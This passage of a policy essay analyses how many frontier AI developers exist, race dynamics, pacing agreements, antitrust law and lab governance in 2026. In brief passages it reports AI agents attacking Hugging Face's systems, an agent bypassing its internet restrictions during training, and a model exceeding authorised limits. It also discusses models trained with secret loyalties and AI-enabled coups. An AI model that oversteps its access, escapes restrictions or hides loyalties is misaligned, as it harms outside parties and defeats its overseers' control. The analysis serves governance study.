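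Several other recent studies also model only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations, since private companies and smaller states may also be racing. Such models can explain why two developers might race, but not how much more dangerous a race among five would be.

### How people behave when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people respond to a rival. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The game lasted at least five rounds,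 and then each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

The experimenters' preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later analysis of 338 participants, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The effect of being behind was weak, and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

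If developers behave like these players, a deal that helps a trailing developer catch up has two opposite effects. The trailing developer has less reason to gamble, but the leader can't be as careful without risking its lead. Armstrong and colleagues' rule includes only the second effect, because their leader always chooses a safety level that keeps the runner-up from gambling. The experiment can't show which effect is larger in practice, because each pair had the same number of competitors and an unsafe player risked only its own winnings.

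### Can safety pay?

In the 2013 model, precautions only slow a team down. Supporters of a race to the top, however, think that customers, employees and governments will favour careful developers, so each developer will try to be safer than the others. An article from the Civitas Institute argues that a competitive market can work this way if customers understand the risks of the products they choose. It points to progress in independent research on how models behave and in laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose some safety information.

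A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much such rewards could matter. Suppose safer developers earn extra revenue and spend it on research, so that each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit. The runner-up must then give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader can maintain a safety level of 2Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead (Δ) of 0.3, the risk falls from 70% to 40%. If safety didn't reduce speed at all, the leader could be completely safe however close its rivals were.

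It is less clear that frontier developers would receive these rewards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several that build competing products on it. In the model, competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because the product makers keep part of the benefit of its safety work. A frontier developer that sells its model to other companies is in the supplier's position, although many also sell chatbots directly to the public.

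The kind of risk also matters. Tsoy is concerned with harms such as toxic output, misinformation and misuse, and customers can notice at least some of these and leave. But customers have no good way to compare two developers' chances of losing control of a future system.

Fewer developers could also weaken a race to the top. A company that dislikes one developer's safety record can move its business elsewhere only if another developer offers a comparable model. It would have more options with eight developers near the frontier than with two, when the only alternative might have a safety record that is no better. The theoretical models that predict a safer race with fewer teams leave out this effect.

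### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

A change Anthropic made to its policy in 2026 closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, and the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

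Anthropic has rarely had such a lead on Epoch's index, and even its five-point lead in November 2026 lasted only about a week. If these scores are a fair guide, the conditions for a pause almost never arose.

The change is good evidence that a frontier developer considers its lead when deciding how careful to be. It is much weaker evidence that the number of developers matters, since one close competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the pledge. The policy would work the same way if Anthropic and OpenAI were the only developers left.

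OpenAI's behaviour that summer fits the rule less well. In July its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

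OpenAI stopped again the following month, after an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

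OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic when it began these pauses, so under the rule it should have had hardly any room for caution. One explanation is that the accidents harmed OpenAI more than its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the 2013 model, a disaster hurts every firm equally. But a developer whose agents break into another company's systems has to answer to that company, to its own customers and to governments, which gives it a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

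The pauses may also have set OpenAI back only slightly. It matched Anthropic's record with a later model in November, although it might have been ahead if it had never stopped. And the pauses followed failures. Competition may have been one reason OpenAI trained and tested such capable agents before it could contain them, in which case the same events would be evidence of both the pressure to race and a limit to that pressure.

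None of this shows how OpenAI would have behaved with fewer rivals. It had several in the summer of 2026, and there is no comparable period in which it had only one. But the number of labs could affect how the others respond when one slows down. In Gan's model, if N labs start level and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's business. With two labs, the rival always slows. The threshold is three times the business with three labs, eight times with four, and fifteen times with five. If the prize is below the threshold, the others speed up.

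A much larger slowdown by one of three labs has more effect, but still far less than if all three slowed down. In Gan's example, if one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter as much as it would if all three stopped together. Outsiders can't check this against OpenAI's pauses because Anthropic and Google don't publish how they divide their computing power from week to week.

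## Fewer developers and agreements on safety

A developer that slows down alone may just lose the lead to a rival, so developers that want more time for safety work have a reason to slow down together. Such an agreement should be easier to keep with fewer developers, because each one has to trust or watch all the others. The number of pairs among n developers is n(n − 1)/2, so ten developers form 45 pairs, five form 10 and three form 3.

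### The gain from cheating

In the standard economic model of a price agreement, n equal firms share a market. While they all keep prices high, the market yields a total profit of 1 in each period, and each firm gets 1/n. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns 1 for one period. The others then stop cooperating, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero from then on.

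Let δ be the value a firm puts today on a unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the agreement is worth

(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(n(1 − δ)),

and breaking it is worth 1. The firms therefore keep the agreement if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For an agreement to hold, ten firms must value the next period at no less than 0.90 of the present one, five firms at no less than 0.80, and three at no less than 0.67. A firm that cheats in a market of ten gains nine-tenths of the market for one period and loses only its original tenth in each later period, while a firm that cheats in a market of three gains two-thirds and then loses a third.

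A promise to delay a training run, or to finish certain tests before a release, creates a similar temptation, because each developer would like to get ahead while the others keep the promise. On the count that includes Google and Inflection, Microsoft's deal with Inflection reduced the number of developers near the frontier from five to four. This lowered the number of pairs of developers from 10 to 6 and the required δ from 0.80 to 0.75. By August 2026 there were eight such developers, with 28 pairs and a required δ of 0.875, so newcomers had more than offset any help from the deal.

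### Why safety is harder to police than prices

A shop can see a competitor's new price on the day it changes, but a developer might not learn of a rival's secret training run until the model comes out. If the others take T periods to notice a breach, the cheat has the market to itself for that time, and the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n. If developers value each quarter at 95% of the one before, an agreement among three holds if they can detect a breach within seven quarters. Five developers would have to detect it within four quarters, and ten within two.

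Arms control has the same difficulty. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. The later SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union capped missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

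Inspectors inside the companies could shorten the delay. If all the developers trusted the same inspector, each would also need only one relationship instead of one with every other developer. Ten developers would need 10 relationships instead of 45, five would need 5 instead of 10, and three would need 3 either way. Good inspection therefore removes much of the advantage of having few developers.

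The model also assumes that the firms are equal. If they are not, a firm with market share s keeps the agreement only if δ is at least 1 − s, so the smallest firm has the most reason to cheat. If three firms have 50%, 40% and 10%, the smallest needs a δ of 0.90, as it would in a market of ten equal firms. If the largest firm absorbs it, the shares become 60% and 40%, and a δ of 0.60 is enough. A trailing lab is probably less of a threat to an agreement than this suggests, since it may not have the chips to take over the whole market. But the threat of future competition does little to deter a developer of any size that expects its next model to decide the race permanently.

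If developers outside a safety agreement ignore it, the agreement can delay its members' progress by about as much as their lead before the outsiders catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports his estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American labs slowed to half speed and the Chinese labs did not slow, the lead would disappear in 12 to 24 months, and by then the American labs would be six to 12 months behind their original schedule. A complete stop would use up the lead faster but produce the same delay.

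The outsiders might slow down a little too, since they learn partly from the leaders' models. Amodei would also restrict their access to advanced chips. The New Indian Express doubts that this is enough, citing a two-player model in which a laggard sprints while the leader pauses. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop.

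### What became of the absorbed labs' pledges

A safety pledge binds the company that makes it, so a team that changes employers is no longer covered by its old employer's pledges. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect the trained parameters from theft. Eight more companies joined that September. Adept and Character.AI were in neither group.

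The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. Inflection said Inflection-2.5 was close to GPT-4, so some of these promises may never have applied to anything Inflection built.

Sixteen companies signed a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework defining intolerable levels of severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels. Inflection signed even though almost its whole team had gone to Microsoft two months earlier. It could hardly do the kind of training the commitments covered any more, so counting signatories would have overstated the number of developers by one.

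| Startup | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Buyer | Did the buyer sign both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Signed | Signed, after its team had left | Microsoft | Yes |
| Adept | Did not sign | Did not sign | Amazon | Yes |
| Character.AI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Google | Yes |

Inflection also published a policy on frontier safety around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI-testing non-profit METR, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, but Inflection is not one of them. Adept and Character.AI are not known to have published a framework for severe risks.

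On paper, the deals moved researchers to companies that had promised more on safety. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024, three months before Noam Shazeer returned to work on Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, so Adept's team had worked at Amazon for about eight months without one, and Inflection's at Microsoft for about eleven. These frameworks deal with severe risks such as help with biological weapons, and an office agent like Amazon's Nova Act may never be capable enough for the strictest rules to apply. Each company can also rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. Researchers also move again, and Amazon's promises did not cover David Luan's work after he left to start something new.

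The deals also brought these teams into companies that already cooperated on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. None of the three startups belonged to it. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. This cooperation among a few companies is useful, but it doesn't limit how fast they train models.

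### The calls to slow down in 2026

The first proposals of 2026 were only for ways to make a later slowdown possible. In June, Anthropic suggested that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatures show support inside competing companies but do not commit the companies themselves.

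By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for it because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He proposed three steps.

In the first step, every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that these limits could cover the computing power used for training, the kind of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify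 that they comply.

The order of the steps fits the theory of repeated agreements because evaluators can catch a breach early. Without them, a limit on speed would depend on trust. The steps can overlap, though, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should set voluntary standards while they wait for laws.

OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators with the same kind of access, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. The promise covered only the first step. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, but neither endorsement set a limit on training.

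Mark Zuckerberg did not go along. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that on 15 September he implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His chief scientist had signed the employees' statement seven weeks earlier. Meta was behind the leaders but among the eight developers near the frontier that August, so a pact without it would have left a capable competitor free to catch up.

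Governments were no more enthusiastic about the proposal. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the channel does not limit what AI systems either country trains.

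### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for unintended access to other systems, have an internal team check that monitoring, have an outside auditor assess it, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

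The accord contains no request for companies to slow down, so Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his mind. He welcomed its promise of "robust internal controls and multiple layers of audits" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies agreed on how to check their own controls but put off the harder question of how fast to move.

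Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Their companies had hired the teams from Inflection and Adept, so any members of those teams still there were working outside the accord. The three Chinese developers near the frontier in August did not sign either, nor did new labs such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. The signers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the only three developers near the frontier in November, according to known scores.

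Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that its rivals may not trust, which loses the main advantage of inspection, that competitors can rely on one source and stop watching each other.

Existing law may make the promises slightly enforceable. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly claims to have controls it lacks might be held legally responsible for the claim, though no one has yet tested this with promises made under the accord.

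The administration also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials in October. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Where the efforts stood in December

White House officials met the six signers again on 3 December and set the accord's first deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then too. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but there is still no penalty for missing one.

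Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises both Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but doubts that either company shows them everything an employee could see, because both have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects to the choice of evaluators. It reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, and that a funder of METR has personal ties to Anthropic's leadership. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's compliance would reasonably want to know who pays the evaluators.

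In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a more general pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version for itself and put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the proposed audits would let a regulator forbid the release of a model it found too dangerous.

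Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each lab would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. An evaluator could check a waiting period from a company's records of when it used which model, but a cap on intelligence would first require rival labs to agree on how to measure intelligence. The two leading labs would also have to agree on which kind of limit to ask the others to accept.

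Mustafa Suleyman said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". In 2023 he had led an independent company that signed the White House commitments, and he was now an executive at a company that had stayed out of the accord. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

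### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

The repeated-game condition is a standard explanation of why cartels last longer in markets with few firms. Competition authorities therefore have the most reason to distrust an agreement under the same conditions that make it likely to hold. If three developers controlled the frontier and agreed to release better models more slowly, their customers would wait longer for those models and might pay more for the old ones, whatever the reason for the delay.

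In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and outright limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that a good safety argument would then probably not save it. They expect a court to view labs more favorably if they jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables.

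The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. AI developers who defend an agreement on safety grounds risk the same outcome. They could say that the dangers of AI are far greater, but they would be making the same kind of argument.

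Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally exchange information about cyber threats without breaking competition law, as long as they did not discuss prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, though it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of information fits the 2014 model fairly well, but Amodei's second step does not.

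*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a further example from OpenAI's charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to artificial general intelligence first. If OpenAI kept that promise, there would be one fewer competing developer, and competition lawyers would see a leading company helping its rival to win.

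### Exemption, guidance or law

Supporters of changing the law argue that even unfounded fear of prosecution can stop useful cooperation. A writer in Lawfare thinks a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the one most likely to cause legal trouble. Another Lawfare article proposes legal safe harbours for responsible coordination. It adds that, until Congress acts, the Justice Department and the FTC could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

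AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the request "moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also see no need for an exemption. Kanter thinks the law already permits genuine work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, said any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting.

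Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance, for instance through business review letters. In these letters, the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert said that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. Guidance looks sensible for shared tests and incident reports. It is less promising for a joint slowdown, because a government promise not to sue would not necessarily protect the companies from private lawsuits.

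A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of the problem, since companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. It would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate, which is Amodei's main reason for preferring it. The number of developers would then matter less for compliance, because the government, rather than rival companies, would punish violations.

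The strongest doubts are about who would benefit. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of regulation while companies with many small models cannot.

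Accenture's reported fee of $200 million a year is about 0.3% of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The same fee would use up a tenth of Thinking Machines' original $2 billion every year. A smaller lab would presumably pay less, but some audit costs don't depend on a company's size. Expensive compliance would also give a struggling lab another reason to accept a licensing-and-hiring deal, so a safety law could reduce the number of developers even if it didn't forbid anyone to compete.

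Some rules would not favour the incumbents. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to new models that advance the frontier. If Congress wrote the longer wait in the same way, the leader would have to stop for up to 90 days while a follower carried on. The follower could catch up in that time, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. To protect new developers, lawmakers could combine such a wait with audits that cost more for companies that use more computing power.

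## Who controls advanced AI when fewer firms build it

When a startup's team joins a larger firm through a licensing-and-hiring deal, the larger firm decides what the team builds from then on and who may use it. A waiting period can limit how fast a developer moves, but it leaves those decisions with the developer.

### What passes to the buyer

Google had refused to release the chatbot that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built before they left to found Character.AI. After they returned in 2024, Google again decided when the public would see their work.

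The buyer also chooses what the team trains and for whom. At Microsoft, Inflection's researchers worked mainly on Copilot instead of Pi. Amazon decides which customers can use the agents that Adept's team helped build. A buyer can also stop a training run, perhaps over a danger the startup's founders would have dismissed, so the transfer isn't necessarily bad for safety.

Founders may influence more AI after these deals than before. Mustafa Suleyman went from a company of about 70 people to running a division of Microsoft, and Shazeer helped lead Gemini. But both now had superiors who could overrule them.

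A startup's legal duties don't transfer to the company that hires its team. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, so when Inflection's team moved there, the directors overseeing it no longer had that duty.

### Who can overrule the managers

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can overrule management | Public benefit corporation? |
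|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, early 2024 | Its private shareholders | The board, on which the founders had great influence | Yes |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share | The board, or a majority of shareholders by replacing it | No |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, but the founders' shares carry ten votes each | In practice, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | No |
| Meta | Shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Nobody, if Zuckerberg objects | No |
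| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, by replacing directors | Yes |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the rest | The trust, by replacing directors | Yes |

Outside shareholders can do little at a company whose founder has most of the votes. For years, Meta resisted activists who raised child safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. SpaceX's stock market listing likewise left Elon Musk in control. A team that joins Microsoft at least works for a chief executive the board can dismiss, although the board answers to investors, who may want faster releases.

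A legal right to overrule management can also fail when the staff are free to leave together. In November 2023, four months before the Inflection deal, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and nearly all the employees threatened to go. The board had the formal power to keep Altman out, but the offer of a mass hiring was enough to bring him back within five days.

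OpenAI's present structure could also change. If that structure kept OpenAI from getting a good price for its shares, a critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the state attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement with it. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to list its shares but set no date for the listing.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and would have to work through the directors it elects. According to Financial Express, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast their joint 50.1% of shareholder votes. Four of them can therefore decide any general shareholder vote.

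It is less clear who can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a design in which a large majority of stockholders could do so, and the required majority was set to rise as the technology became more powerful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The pseudonymous writer loops points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the trust agreement is not public.

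A vacant board seat can matter as much as these rules. When loops described the board in early October 2026, the trust had filled only three of its four seats. Shareholders had chosen three other directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust therefore needed to fill its fourth seat to have a majority.

Anthropic's board will become harder to replace once most founders have gone and their special share lapses. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This protects the company from a hostile takeover, but it would also slow down shareholders who thought the board was being reckless.

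At the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, however, Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. Anthropic could keep both positions by delaying a particular model it thought unsafe while otherwise keeping pace with its rivals. The founders and the trust would decide which models to delay, under the same competitive pressure as any other board.

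### One Western project or several

If developers kept disappearing, only one would eventually be left. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider that possibility in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They had in mind a deliberate merger of Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence, but many of the effects they describe would follow even if the other projects ended for different reasons.

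A single project would have no Western rival, though teams inside it might still race each other. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that having no Western rival would help much, because governments could also restrain several projects through regulation, and rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a long enough lead to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the United States, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. A government that had centralised AI development to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop.

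They are similarly unsure about the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also attract more determined, and perhaps earlier, attacks. They think centralising is more likely to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China.

Some people oppose having a single project build advanced AI, mainly because it would concentrate power. They argue that the project would control more resources than any one of several projects could, and that no competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell good AI cheaply to everyone else, and it would be more closely entangled with the US government. Its designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but the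 project could later drop any safeguard that was only a policy. Competing companies would still have to offer good products because their survival depends on it.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good, and think nobody should be very confident that it would be good. Their conclusion depends heavily on how they compare the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, and that racing is the main cause, could agree with everything they say about power and still prefer a single project.

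Hadshar and Davidson also admit that they would be wrong if governments proved unable to regulate a race among Western developers. That possibility looks more serious now than when they wrote, because by December 2026 the US government had obtained audits and board committees from the leading companies but no limit on their speed. Even so, Hadshar and Davidson think that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. For example, a central project could do only pre-training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with private companies.

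### From eight developers to five

A fall from eight frontier developers to five would have much milder effects than a fall to one. With five, customers can still switch suppliers, an engineer who distrusts her employer can join a competitor, and a government can buy from more than one company. Most of what Hadshar and Davidson fear would happen when only one developer is left.

Which developers drop out also matters. Three of the eight near the frontier in August 2026 were Chinese. If those three fell behind, five American developers would remain, and the number of Western projects would not change. If Google, Meta and xAI dropped out instead, two American and three Chinese developers would remain, and the West would be much closer to having a single project.

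Rising costs can still leave room for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson observe that a second project has a reason to enter if total revenue is more than twice the cost of one project. Suppose a frontier programme costs $40 billion a year and all the developers together earn $250 billion. Five developers with equal shares would each earn $50 billion and cover their costs, while eight would each earn about $31 billion and lose money. If the largest developer took half the revenue, the remaining $125 billion would support only three others, for a total of four.

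### From fewer developers to a seizure of power

Anyone trying to seize a state has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some could refuse. Capable AI could remove that obstacle by doing their work. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might exploit this. According to its summary, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies would not be immune.

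Their account has three mechanisms. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders. Someone could train a model to have a secret loyalty, so that it serves one person or group while appearing to serve everybody. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the strongest AI abilities in weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking.

Having more developers does little to prevent an AI workforce from being openly loyal to one person. If a president ordered an AI army from one supplier and told it to obey only him, seven other suppliers could not stop him. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within a leading project. Three executives with sole access to their company's best model could misuse it even if there were eight developers.

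The number of independent developers matters more for secret loyalties, because rival labs employ many of the people who could recognise one. Suppose one of n developers has a model with a secret loyalty, and each rival independently has a chance p of exposing it. The chance that at least one rival does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Developers | p = 2% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 79% | 99% |
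| 5 | 8% | 59% | 94% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Going from eight developers to five hardly matters if rivals are good at finding such loyalties. If they are bad at it, each rival adds about the same protection, so losing three of a developer's seven rivals cuts the already small chance of detection by about two-fifths.

The first column seems the most realistic for closed models. A competitor can query a released model but can't examine its parameters, and it has no access to a model the developer uses only internally. It would easily miss a loyalty that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances. Labs that use similar tests would also tend to miss the same things, so adding rivals may help less than the formula implies. Evaluators who work inside the company are probably a better safeguard, and their number doesn't have to fall with the number of developers.

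Researchers hired through these deals keep their expertise. Someone from Character.AI could spot a problem in Gemini more easily from inside Google than from outside. But if she spoke up, she would be accusing her own employer, and she would risk more because fewer labs could hire her afterwards.

Developers have exclusive access to their best systems only if they don't sell them. Competition normally makes them sell, because a company that holds back a good model loses customers to one that doesn't. That pressure would exist with five developers, and also with two unless they colluded. Developers can still resist it, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons despite having strong rivals. Any developer that withholds a model from the public may still have capabilities that nobody outside the company can use.

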